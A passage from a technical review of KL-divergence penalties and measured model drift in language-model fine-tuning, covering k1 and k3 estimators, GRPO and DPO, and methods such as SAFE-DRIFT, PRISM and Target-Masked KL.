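A k3 loss still pulls the model towards the reference, but it balances that pull against the reward differently from a reverse-KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each, "yes" earns a reward of 1, "no" earns nothing, and β is 0.1. With a reverse-KL penalty, the best model gives "no" a probability of 0.0045%. With a forward-KL penalty of the same weight, it gives "no" 4.8%, about a thousand times as much. A developer who believes the code penalises reverse KL will therefore mispredict where training ends up, even if the logged reverse KL is accurate at every step.

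The opposite weakness appears with new behaviour. Liu and colleagues compare the factors that multiply ∇ln π, which are −ln r for the true reverse KL and 1 − r for a k3 loss. If the trained model gives probability 0.9 to an answer that the reference model gave 0.0001, the first factor is 9.1 and the second is just under 1. The k3 factor never exceeds 1, however improbable the reference model finds the answer, but it has no lower limit. If the reference model finds an answer a hundred times more probable than the trained model does, the k3 factor is −99 instead of −4.6, so a single rare sample can cause a very large update.

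### Placing the estimator in the reward

The older method, from the first systems trained on human feedback, subtracts β · k1 from the reward. Reinforcement learning cannot differentiate the reward, which may come from a human judgement or a unit test. Its update treats the reward as a constant and multiplies it by ∇ln π for the sampled answer, so that highly rewarded answers become more probable. A k1 inside the reward therefore contributes k1 · ∇ln π, the first part of the product rule. The second part averages zero for k1, so omitting it does not change the average gradient. Liu and colleagues proved that this equals the gradient of a k2 loss on fresh samples, and the two are in fact equal for each sample, not just on average.

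Moving k3 into the reward does not have the same effect. The algebra gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.368 | 0.4 | −0.202 |
| Exact reverse KL | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0.198 |

The negative sign means that the penalty pushes the trained model further from the reference in this example. The sign can differ for other probabilities, but a penalty that sometimes increases drift is worse than no penalty. In both rows, the two gradients sum to 0.198, so code that uses the same estimator in both the loss and the reward also recovers the right gradient.

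### Long answers and old samples

The two-token example treats an answer as a single choice, but in a real answer each token affects which tokens can follow. Suppose both models start with "A" or "B" with probability 0.5 each. After "A" their distributions are identical, and after "B" they differ by a KL of 1. The KL for the whole answer is 0.5, and the trained model could lower it by choosing "B" less often. This effect contributes 0.25 to the gradient with respect to the logit for "B". A separate penalty on each token leaves out this contribution, because the two models' first-token distributions are identical and the local gradient there is zero.

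Tang and Munos derived this missing part, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the derivation to GRPO. The correct weight for each token includes the log-ratios of all later tokens, so an early token is penalised for the drift it leads to.

The penalty's gradient also differs from the divergence's gradient when the samples come from an older copy of the model. This is common in large training runs, which often make several updates before generating new answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, showed that GRPO's KL term lacks the importance weight needed in this case, which is the current model's probability for the sampled token divided by the older copy's. In the yes/no example, if the older copy gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, the average k3 gradient is 0.76 instead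 of 0.4.

The weight can correct both faults. If the code multiplies k3 by the weight and treats the weight as a constant, the average gradient returns to 0.4, the forward-KL value. If the code also differentiates the weight, the average gradient is 0.198, the exact reverse-KL gradient for that token. Differentiating the weight works even on fresh samples, where every weight equals 1, because the weight still has a gradient. The method by Zhang and colleagues scored up to 6 percentage points above DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, on problems from the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions. The method also changed how training clips large weights and periodically replaced the reference model, so the corrected KL term may account for only part of that gain.

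Later designs choose the estimator to fit the direction of the KL divergence. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the k2 formula for a reverse-KL penalty and the k3 formula for a forward-KL one. For another loss term, it sums over the full vocabulary at each position, which avoids the sampling problem at that position.

### What the placements do in training

Tang and Munos first tested the derivation on a problem with 100 possible outputs, small enough to compute every gradient exactly. They started the trained model far from the reference, applied only the KL penalty with four samples per step, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The KL rose under a k1 loss, as expected from random drift. It fell under a k3 loss, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, the k3 loss led to the model that is optimal for that reward with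 a forward-KL penalty, as the derivation implies.

Their language-model results depended on the size of the drift. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001 and plotted reward against reverse KL. The k3 loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves, probably because the two KL directions nearly coincide when the models are close. A k1 loss had the highest KL for a given reward, whatever the value of β. In another experiment they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two started far apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily lowered the reverse KL, while the k3 loss reduced it only slightly. A gradient that also included each token's effect on later tokens lowered the reverse KL fastest.

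In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of placements, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 in the loss, training became unstable at several of these values. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at all four values, which fits the wrong sign in the table above. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

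Of those two, k1 in the reward gave better accuracy. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama gained more on mathematics (15.9%) than on the sciences (3.7%). The evidence for a general advantage is therefore fairly good, but only Qwen's results support the claim that the correct gradient specifically protects untrained subjects.

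The comparison also holds β equal, and the derivation shows that equal β does not mean equal strength. In the yes/no example, k3 in the loss is twice as strong as k1 in the reward. Higher β lowered accuracy for both placements, so k3 in the loss may have scored worse partly because it was the stronger penalty. Plotting reward against KL, as Tang and Munos did, avoids this problem. Shah and colleagues did measure forward KL at successive checkpoints, on mathematics test problems and on biology questions. It stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as the algebra predicts, but accuracy was lower too. They concluded that the KL curves do not directly explain the difference in accuracy.

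Drawing on these results, Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the KL term wrong, and recommends moving it into the reward. Yao and colleagues found that this advice can fail badly in GRPO itself. They trained three Qwen3 models on about 12,000 mathematics problems, and all three collapsed with the KL term in the reward. The table gives the share of AIME 2025 problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

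| Model | No KL | KL in the loss | KL in the reward | Future-KL correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.8% | 18.3% | collapsed | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.2% | 50.9% | collapsed | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.5% | 22.0% | collapsed | 45.2% |

The cause is how GRPO normalises rewards. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers are all correct and have KLs of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Without a penalty their rewards are equal, so the group has no effect on training. If β · KL is subtracted first, the rewards differ only by the penalty, and normalising them gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These numbers are the same for β = 0.001 as for β = 1, so β does not control the strength of the penalty in such groups. Shah and colleagues avoided the problem in their main experiments because their algorithm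 subtracts an average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

Yao and colleagues' remedy is to normalise the original rewards first and add the KL correction afterwards. In the largest model, this also produced less drift than the conventional KL loss. However, the 4-billion-parameter model scored almost 9 points higher on AIME 2025 with the conventional loss.

### DPO and a penalty on fixed data

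Preference training often does without fresh samples altogether. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the data consists of prompts with two answers each, one of which a person or a model preferred. For each answer y, let

h(y) = ln( trained probability / reference probability ),

and let Δ be h(preferred) − h(rejected). DPO minimises −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

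In DPO, β is the weight of an implied KL penalty, although the loss contains no KL term. If a developer maximises reward minus β times the reverse KL, the best possible model satisfies reward = β · h(y) + a constant for each prompt. DPO puts β · h in place of the reward in a standard model of human preferences and trains the language model directly. If people prefer the first of two answers 70% of the time, the loss is lowest at Δ = ln(0.7/0.3)/β. At that point, the odds between the two answers have shifted 5.4-fold relative to the reference model if β = 0.5, and nearly 4,800-fold if β = 0.1. If each pair appears in the data with only one label, as is common, the loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so β alone never stops the drift.

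The derivation guarantees the link to reverse KL only at the optimum, with enough data to cover every answer. During training the connection is much looser. For small Δ the loss is approximately

ln 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8.

The middle term raises the preferred answer, and the last acts as the penalty. If both answers were fresh samples from the trained model, the gradient of Δ² would be exactly four times the reverse-KL gradient, for the same reason that a k2 loss works. This relationship does not hold on stored pairs.

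Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives A 40%, B 40% and C 20%. The preference data compares only A and B.

| Trained model (A, B, C) | Δ | Implied penalty, Δ² | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 12.5%, 7.5%, 80% | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

DPO's loss is identical for the first two models, although the second has moved most of its probability to an answer that nobody rated. Between the first model and the third, the implied penalty falls to zero and the reverse KL rises about thirtyfold. Nothing in the loss pushes the model towards C, but the same weights determine the probability of every answer, so an update that makes B less likely can make C more likely. The loss does not measure that increase. The DPO penalty on the training pairs can therefore be low while drift is large, even if the code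 is correct and the model has not memorised the pairs.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (July 2024, revised February 2025), argue that the implied penalty would be too weak even at the optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best model under a reverse-KL penalty of strength β can make an answer up to about exp(R/β) times as probable as the reference model does. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this limit is about 22,000. This matters most for answers that the reference model rarely gives, because the data contains few of them and the learned reward is least reliable there.

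Huang and colleagues' alternative adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. Chi-squared grows with the ratio of the two probabilities, while KL grows with its logarithm. Making a one-in-10,000 answer nearly certain gives a KL divergence of about 9.2 but an average ratio of about 10,000. Their method replaces ln(ratio) in the DPO loss with ratio + ln(ratio), which lowers the limit on the ratio from about exp(R/β) to about 1 + R/β, or 11 when R/β is 10. They proved that the amount of data their method needs depends on how well the data covers the model one hopes to match. For DPO, it depends on the worst-covered model that training could reach.

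The proof concerns reward, not drift, and it assumes that the preference pairs come from the reference model and that implied rewards stay within a fixed range for all answers. Without these assumptions, the chi-squared loss is also unaffected by the move to C in the third row of the table, where the ratios for A and B are both 0.25. Adding an ordinary training loss on the reference model's own answers would penalise the move, since that amounts to a forward-KL penalty. Several papers from 2024 proposed this combination, but Huang and colleagues showed that it also lacks the general guarantee unless the set of possible models is convex, which is not the case for language models.

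Tuning β does not necessarily help. Huang and colleagues constructed a theoretical example in which, at every β, DPO either exploits errors in the learned reward or stays too close to the reference model, while the chi-squared version avoids both problems at some β. In reinforcement learning with fresh samples, Shah and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they raised β from 0.05 to 1, and a run on code reasoning did best with no KL penalty. The derivations published since 2024 mostly concern fresh samples. They explain which losses have the right gradient in that setting, but they do not solve the problem of unrated answers in stored preference data.

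### The two directions of KL under a stronger β

Even a penalty with the correct gradient may leave one direction of drift largely in place. *ARMOR* penalised reverse KL in its reinforcement-learning experiments, and raising β reduced reverse KL sharply but forward KL much more slowly. A developer who measured only reverse KL would have concluded that β had controlled the drift, although the model still failed to produce many of the reference model's answers.

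The gradients may explain this. Suppose that "no", which the reference model gives half the time, has fallen to 0.01% in the trained model. The forward-KL gradient with respect to the logit is then 0.5, and the reverse-KL gradient is 0.0009. Reverse KL gives almost no weight to an answer that has nearly vanished, so a higher β multiplies a very small gradient. Sampling makes this worse, because "no" would turn up about once in 10,000 samples and most batches would not contain it.

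In the yes/no example, the formula for the best possible model gives the opposite pattern to *ARMOR*, with the forward KL responding more to β than the reverse KL does. With a reward of 1 for "yes", doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the reverse KL at the optimum only from 0.69 to 0.65, but lowers the forward KL from 4.3 to 1.8. One small example does not describe a language model, but the contrast suggests that the slow fall in forward KL reflects the course of training more than the optimum itself. Shah and colleagues also cite 2026 work by GX-Chen and colleagues, which found that the range of answers a model keeps depends less on the direction of the KL than on β and on the size of the rewards relative to the reference model's probabilities.

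### From a correct gradient to low drift

A derivation shows which quantity the average gradient reduces for a stated loss and a stated source of samples. This is enough to reject a k1 loss without an experiment, and to show that a k3 loss controls forward KL. Shah and colleagues also checked the answer numerically, using a model of binary sequences small enough for an exact gradient. They compared that gradient with the average sampled gradient for each placement, and only k1 in the reward matched it. A developer can run the same test on a training library in minutes, and it would catch a swapped argument or a missing importance weight as well as an error in the algebra.

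The average gradient is only one influence on the final model. Batches are finite, the reward opposes the penalty, and steps outside the derivation, such as GRPO's normalisation, can change the penalty. For these reasons, early practice was to adjust β during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to train language models with human feedback set a target KL, then continually raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below. Many current recipes use a small constant β or none, which removes that feedback. An adaptive controller would also quickly reveal a k1 loss, because β would keep rising while the KL failed to respond.

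Every formula above averages over the training prompts, so neither the algebra nor the controller addresses memorisation. Even the exact reverse-KL gradient lowers drift only on those prompts, so detecting memorisation still requires measuring drift on held-out prompts.

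## Direct measurement: drift on data the penalty never saw

Measuring drift on held-out inputs involves several choices, and some can change the result more than tenfold or reverse the ranking of two models.

### A measurement protocol

Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how far each had moved from the original. In on-policy self-distillation, a model answers a question and learns to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that has extra help, such as a worked solution. The versions differed in their training data (logic puzzles, questions that combine several facts, or mathematics), in the kind of help, and in whether the help was written by a larger model or the model itself. The same measurements would work for a drift penalty, although the study did not test one.

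The trained model answers each held-out question, and the researchers save the answers. They then run both models on each saved answer and record the probability each model assigns to every vocabulary token at every position. They compute the reverse KL from these probabilities. Summing over the full vocabulary avoids the noise of the sampled estimators in the previous section.

The measured drift depends on which model writes the text. Suppose every answer starts with "A" or "B". The reference model's answers start with "B" 1% of the time, and the trained model's 40% of the time. After "A" the two models are identical, and after "B" they differ by 2 nats. That difference adds 0.02 nats to the average on text from the reference model and 0.8 nats on text from the trained model. New behaviour therefore shows up mainly in text from the trained model, and lost behaviour shows up mainly in text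 from the reference model.

Researchers can also use text that neither model wrote, such as an encyclopedia article. Runs are then easy to compare because the text never changes. But as Jung and colleagues point out, the average KL on fixed text is not generally the KL between the models' distributions over whole answers, so researchers can't use it with Pinsker's inequality to limit how often a behaviour occurs in those answers.

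Davion and Rui used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. This makes the result repeatable but covers only one answer per question. In the example, a greedy answer from the trained model always starts with "A", so the measurement would miss the 2-nat difference after "B". Sampling several answers per question would catch it but take more compute.

The choice of unit had the largest effect on their results. The table shows four of the versions, all trained with help from the larger model.

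| Training data and kind of help | Average answer length | KL per token | KL per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, worked solutions | 5 tokens | 4.10 | 20.6 |
| Logic puzzles, feedback | 336 tokens | 0.09 | 25.7 |
| Mathematics, worked solutions | 240 tokens | 1.03 | 40.1 |
| Mathematics, rephrased questions | 609 tokens | 0.02 | 8.2 |

The first version drifted 46 times as much as the second when measured per token, but the second drifted 25% more when measured per answer. Across all 27 versions, the Spearman correlation between the two measures was −0.148, on a scale where 1 means they rank the versions in the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. A penalty that only shortened answers could therefore lower the KL per answer without making the models more alike at any given token. Reporting both measures along with the answer length guards against this.

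Even "per token" is ambiguous. The third row gives 1.03 nats per token, but dividing its 40.1 nats by 240 tokens gives 0.17. Davion and Rui averaged within each answer and then across answers, so a five-token answer counts as much as a 500-token one, whereas the division pools all the tokens. Either method is legitimate, but a paper that uses one for the penalised run and the other for the baseline could report a sixfold improvement that isn't real.

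Davion and Rui express uncertainty in accuracy with paired bootstrap intervals. They score both models on the same 1,000 questions, take the difference on each question, and resample those differences 10,000 times. The same method works for comparing KL between a penalised and an unpenalised run. Suppose KL varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.30, but the difference between the two runs on the same prompt has a standard deviation of only 0.05. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is 0.0025. If each run used its own 400 prompts, the standard error would be 0.021, and a true reduction of 0.02 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

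These intervals account for the choice of questions but not for randomness in training. Each of the 27 versions came from a single training run, and the paper gives no intervals for KL, so the smaller differences in drift might not recur in a second run. The researchers did decide in advance to use the final checkpoint, which avoids the bias of choosing one by its test score.

On mathematics, eight of the nine versions showed no clear change in accuracy but still drifted from the original by 7 to 44 nats per answer, so failing to learn the task did not prevent drift.

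### SAFE-DRIFT: predicted and realised drift

Jung and colleagues tried to control drift by choosing the training data. Their method, SAFE-DRIFT, picks examples from a large pool so that the update should improve the target task while keeping predicted drift within a budget. They then compared the predicted drift with the realised KL on held-out reference data and with the change in benchmark scores on the abilities they wanted to preserve.

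The prediction uses the Fisher approximation from the first section, ½ · Δθᵀ F Δθ. To compute F, one samples outputs from the reference model and takes the gradient s of each output's log-probability with respect to the weights. F is the average of s·sᵀ over these samples. KL is zero before training and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero, and the drift from a small update grows roughly with the square of the update's size.

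The yes/no example has a single weight, the logit for "yes", and F is p(1 − p), where p is the reference model's probability of "yes".

| "Yes" before and after | Fisher approximation | True forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 99% to 50% | 0.10 | 0.64 |

The approximation is excellent for the small change in the first row, tolerable in the second, and too low by a factor of six in the third. The third estimate is so low because F is tiny wherever the reference model gives one outcome nearly all the probability. The approximation can therefore badly underestimate drift when fine-tuning shifts probability away from that outcome.

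F also has an entry for every pair of weights, which is too many to store for a large model. Jung and colleagues worked only with the LoRA weights and kept the 64 to 512 most sensitive directions. Movement in any other direction adds nothing to the predicted drift.

The reference data was split in half, with F estimated on one half and the realised drift measured as KL on the other. One experiment trained on medical exam questions and used reference data on social bias and truthfulness, while another trained on emotional-support dialogue and used school mathematics as reference data. Across runs with different drift budgets and other settings, the predicted drift ranked the medical runs almost perfectly (Spearman correlation 0.967 with realised drift) and the dialogue runs moderately well (0.670).

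Those correlations compare SAFE-DRIFT runs with one another, and predicted drift was a much poorer guide for comparing SAFE-DRIFT with other ways of choosing data. In a programming experiment on OLMo-2-7B, SAFE-DRIFT's predicted drift was about a twelfth of that for randomly chosen examples, but its realised KL was slightly higher (0.0127 against 0.0106). Across five models, SAFE-DRIFT always had the lowest predicted drift but had the lowest realised KL on only two, one of them a tie. This mismatch resembles the selection bias described in the theory section. The prediction also assumes one small training step, while real training takes many.

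Most of SAFE-DRIFT's reduction in drift on these five models probably came from training on less data. It reduced the realised KL by 31% to 60% compared with training on the whole pool, but it used only 15% of the examples, and training on a random 15% reduced KL by 20% to 66%. SAFE-DRIFT did have an advantage over random selection on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it scored 15 percentage points higher on the programming test with slightly less drift.

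#### The KL penalty and its cost

For comparison, Jung and colleagues added a forward-KL penalty on reference text to two existing selection methods. LESS picks examples whose gradients point in the same direction as the target task's, and Prismatic Synthesis picks a varied set. The researchers tried λ = 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and chose among them by a combined validation score for the target and reference tasks.

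Held-out KL fell consistently as λ rose. Across the three positive values of λ, the correlation between λ and held-out KL was −0.949 for LESS and −0.896 for Prismatic in the medical experiment, and −0.949 for both in the dialogue experiment. If there were three runs at each λ, as in the paper's main experiments, −0.949 would be the strongest correlation possible, because runs with the same λ are tied. A correlation of −0.949 would then mean that every run with a larger λ had a lower held-out KL than every run with a smaller one.

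This is good evidence against pure memorisation, which would leave held-out KL about the same, but it does not rule out partial memorisation. The tables do not report KL on the text used to compute the penalty, so the gap between that KL and held-out KL is unknown.

Under-adaptation is harder to judge from the medical experiment's results at the chosen λ. The table includes DSIR, which selects examples whose wording resembles the target data.

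| Method | λ | Change in target accuracy (points) | Change in reference score (points) | Held-out KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR, no penalty | – | +3.6 | −8.1 | 4.21 |
| SAFE-DRIFT, no penalty | – | +3.4 | −3.5 | 4.00 |
| LESS with penalty | 0.1 | +2.1 | +0.7 | 1.97 |
| Prismatic with penalty | 1 | +3.0 | +0.9 | 1.53 |

The penalised runs had less than half the KL of the others and kept their reference scores. They also gained somewhat less on the target task, although the gains have standard deviations of 0.6 to 2.0 points. Jung and colleagues conclude that the penalty generally reduced target accuracy. A proper test would compare LESS and Prismatic each with and without the penalty, but this table omits the unpenalised versions. The paper's main results include them, with gains of 2.1 and 2.7 points, almost the same as with the penalty. But SAFE-DRIFT gained only 1.5 points there, compared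 with 3.4 in this table, so the two sets of results are not comparable. Under-adaptation may therefore explain part of the reduction in KL.

The penalty also did not bring drift close to zero. KL was still 1.53 nats per token, about fifty times the value in the prompt-editing study described in the first section.

DSIR and SAFE-DRIFT had similar KL, but DSIR lost 8.1 points in reference score and SAFE-DRIFT lost 3.5. KL matched changes in score even less well in the dialogue experiment. Fine-tuning on dialogue improved school mathematics by 6 to 8 points, and λ = 0 was selected in validation for both LESS and Prismatic. SAFE-DRIFT had the highest held-out KL of the methods compared, 0.391, and also the largest improvement in mathematics. Higher λ still reduced KL here, but the drift it removed was apparently not harmful.

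#### More replay, more drift

Jung and colleagues also tested replay in the programming experiment by mixing some of the reference data into training. The reference data was StereoSet, a collection of sentences with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical endings. Held-out KL rose with the amount of replay for every selection method.

| Selection method | KL with no replay | KL with 10% replay | KL with 20% replay |
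|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | 0.0110 | 0.0190 | 0.0223 |
| LESS | 0.0098 | 0.0152 | 0.0181 |
| Prismatic | 0.0129 | 0.0197 | 0.0230 |

Replay hurt the target task as well. The three methods improved the programming score by about 12 points without replay, but by only 1 to 5 points with it. The runs with replay learned less and drifted more, so they match neither the controlled nor the under-adapted row of the invented table.

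A likely reason is that replay trains the model to predict the stored text, while a KL penalty trains it to reproduce the reference model's probabilities, and these goals can conflict. The researchers replayed equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical endings, but the original model preferred the stereotypical ending 64.9% of the time. More replay therefore moves the model further from its original preferences. The reduced bias may well be an improvement, but it counts as drift. Replaying text that the reference model wrote itself, as Marek and colleagues did, should reduce this conflict.

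### PRISM: a penalty on internal features

Lin and Sun (2026), in *PRISM*, penalised changes in a model's internal features instead of its output probabilities. Just before a language model chooses a token, it has a list of several thousand numbers, its final features, which its last layer converts into probabilities. Let Z₀ be a table of these features for the original model, with one row per token, and Zₜ the same table for the fine-tuned model. Their similarity is

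Ω = (sum of the products of matching entries in Z₀ and Zₜ) / (‖Z₀‖ · ‖Zₜ‖),

where ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is the cosine similarity of the two tables. It equals 1 if they are identical or differ only by a positive scale factor.

Suppose there are two tokens and two features. The original rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning changes the second to (0.6, 0.8). The products of matching entries sum to 1.8 and each matrix has norm √2, so Ω = 1.8/2 = 0.9.

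Ω is linked to the loss by an exact identity. If ρ₀ and ρₜ are the root-mean-square lengths of the rows, the average squared distance between matching rows is

(ρ₀ − ρₜ)² + 2ρ₀ρₜ(1 − Ω).

In the example, both lengths are 1 and the distance is 0.2. Lin and Sun proved that if fine-tuning leaves the last layer unchanged, the average loss changes by at most a constant times the square root of this distance. The bound is too loose to predict the size of the change (in one case it was 261 nats when the real change was 2.6), so they use it only to rank models.

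The penalty is λ(1 − Ω), computed at every training step on 32 fixed sequences from the same task as the fine-tuning data but not included in it. The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for 300 steps on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, then measured Ω and forgetting on five other benchmarks. These benchmarks' data is distributed differently from TruthfulQA, so they test more than memorisation of the 32 sequences. Forgetting means the absolute change in loss on the correct answers, so a decrease in loss also counts.

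| Benchmark | Ω, no penalty | Ω, replay | Ω, penalty | Forgetting, no penalty | Forgetting, replay | Forgetting, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 0.916 | 0.918 | 0.932 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 0.943 | 0.945 | 0.954 | 0.134 | 0.103 | 0.112 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.923 | 0.935 | 0.948 | 1.337 | 1.191 | 1.054 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.821 | 2.583 | 2.388 | 2.124 |
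| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.991 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.134 | 0.126 | 0.097 |
| Average | 0.906 | 0.915 | 0.931 | 0.843 | 0.764 | 0.681 |

Replay used the same 32 sequences, so the comparison separates the effect of the penalty from that of the data. The penalty gave the highest Ω on all five benchmarks and reduced average forgetting by 19%, compared with 9% for replay. Most of the reduction came from SQuAD and TriviaQA, though the model still forgot a great deal on both. The best λ, 1.0, was the largest Lin and Sun tried, so a stronger penalty might have worked better.

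A model could easily memorise 32 sequences that it sees 300 times, but memorisation alone would not raise Ω on five unrelated benchmarks. The researchers also repeated the run with four separate draws each of 8, 16 and 32 sequences. Average forgetting was between 0.666 and 0.716 in all twelve runs, compared with 0.843 without the penalty. If the effect depended on memorising particular examples, it would probably vary more. The result tables omit Ω on the penalty sequences, so we can't tell how much weaker the effect was on the benchmarks.

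#### Comparison at similar target loss

To test for under-adaptation, Lin and Sun compared the feature penalty with other methods, using the setting of each method whose target loss was closest to the feature penalty's. These methods include L2-SP, the plain squared-distance weight penalty from the first section, and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the version weighted by F. The results are averages of three training runs.

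| Method | Average forgetting | Target loss |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.815 | 0.950 |
| Replay | 0.771 | 0.899 |
| L2-SP | 0.763 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 0.751 | 0.905 |
| Feature penalty | 0.680 | 0.872 |
| Training only the top 16 layers | 0.404 | 0.924 |

The model trained with the feature penalty had the lowest target loss, so under-adaptation can't explain why it forgot less than the unpenalised model. It also forgot less than the models trained with replay, L2-SP or EWC in all three training runs. The unpenalised model's high target loss suggests that it had begun to overfit, and the feature penalty may have limited overfitting.

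Training only the top 16 layers halved forgetting. Lin and Sun attribute this to learning less of the task, and the method did learn less than fine-tuning with the feature penalty. But it reached a lower target loss than fine-tuning without a penalty, so under-adaptation doesn't explain why it forgot less than that baseline. It remains unclear whether it would still forget less than the feature penalty method at a target loss of 0.872.

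#### Where the feature penalty did not help

The penalty was less successful when the researchers fine-tuned Llama on BBQ, a test of social bias. It raised average Ω from 0.93 to 0.98, removing about three-quarters of the feature drift, but average forgetting rose slightly, from 0.179 to 0.195. On ARC, Ω rose from 0.880 to 0.976 while forgetting nearly doubled, from 0.078 to 0.154. On MMLU, Ω rose from 0.874 to 0.976 and forgetting from 0.353 to 0.500. But forgetting fell by 88% on TriviaQA and 79% on GSM8K.

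Neither memorisation nor under-adaptation explains this. The penalty reduced the drift it targeted on data it never used, but the features that changed were apparently not the ones that mattered for ARC and MMLU. Like a plain weight penalty, Ω treats all directions alike, although the last layer depends heavily on some features and barely on others.

On Qwen3-8B, the penalty had almost no drift to correct. Without it, average Ω was already 0.991 after training on TruthfulQA and 0.999 after BBQ. Average forgetting was 0.263 without the penalty and 0.270 with it for TruthfulQA, and 0.112 in both cases for BBQ. A low drift score on this model is weak evidence that the penalty works, because drift is also low without it.

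### Target-Masked KL: a penalty that leaves the right answer free

In *Mask the Target*, Xu, Garg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the conflict between the new task and a penalty computed on the fine-tuning data. At each position, their method, Target-Masked KL, deletes the training text's next token from both models' distributions, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and computes the forward KL between the results. The task loss can then raise the probability of the correct token while the penalty preserves the relative probabilities of the others.

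Suppose the correct token is C. The original model gives C 10%, A 60% and B 30%.

| Fine-tuned model (C, A, B) | Full forward KL | Target-Masked KL |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 13.3%, 6.7% | 1.15 | 0 |
| 80%, 6.7%, 13.3% | 1.35 | 0.23 |

Both fine-tuned models have learned C equally well. The first still prefers A to B by two to one, so the masked penalty is zero, although the full KL is 1.15. The second has reversed that preference, and the masked penalty is positive. The general identity is

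full KL = KL for "C or not C" + (1 − p) · masked KL,

where p is the original model's probability of C. In the second row, 1.15 + 0.9 × 0.23 = 1.35. Xu and colleagues keep only the masked KL and drop the factor (1 − p), which improved retention in their tests.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 3,000 mathematics examples and Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 biomedical documents from PubMed. The training data contained no old text to replay. They measured retention on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia articles, and LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages. The scores are perplexities (the exponential of the average loss per token), and lower is better. The table shows results for standard LoRA with λ = 1.

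| Model | Target perplexity | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, original | 3.21 | 16.46 | 35.68 |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 3.05 | 22.58 | 50.59 |
| Fine-tuned, Target-Masked KL | 2.87 | 17.17 | 36.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 7.18 | 8.69 | 23.43 |
| Fine-tuned, no penalty | 6.43 | 10.28 | 31.18 |
| Fine-tuned, Target-Masked KL | 6.55 | 8.53 | 23.32 |

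On the smaller model, the penalty prevented 88% of the damage on WikiText and 95% on LAMBADA, and the model learned more of the target task than it did without the penalty, so under-adaptation can't explain the result. With the penalty, the larger model kept about 85% of its improvement on PubMed, and the damage on the other two datasets disappeared. Learning 15% less seems too little to explain this, though a comparison at equal perplexity would settle it.

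The same experiments include a clear case of under-adaptation. VeRA, a variant of LoRA with about 1% as many trainable weights, lowered the small model's target perplexity only to 3.15. WikiText perplexity did not rise even without a penalty. VeRA had mostly prevented the model from learning the target data, so the WikiText score alone could be mistaken for evidence that it prevented forgetting.

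#### Evidence against memorisation

The penalty uses the fine-tuning text, so new text from the same source is a true held-out set. On held-out mathematics, Xu and colleagues measured a masked KL of 0.50 to 0.81 without the penalty and 0.05 to 0.07 with it, across four variants of LoRA. They trained each variant only once, but the reduction is large and consistent. They don't report the KL on the training text, but KL can't be negative, so with the penalty the held-out KL can exceed the training KL by at most 0.07. Memorisation therefore explains little, if any, of the low held-out KL.

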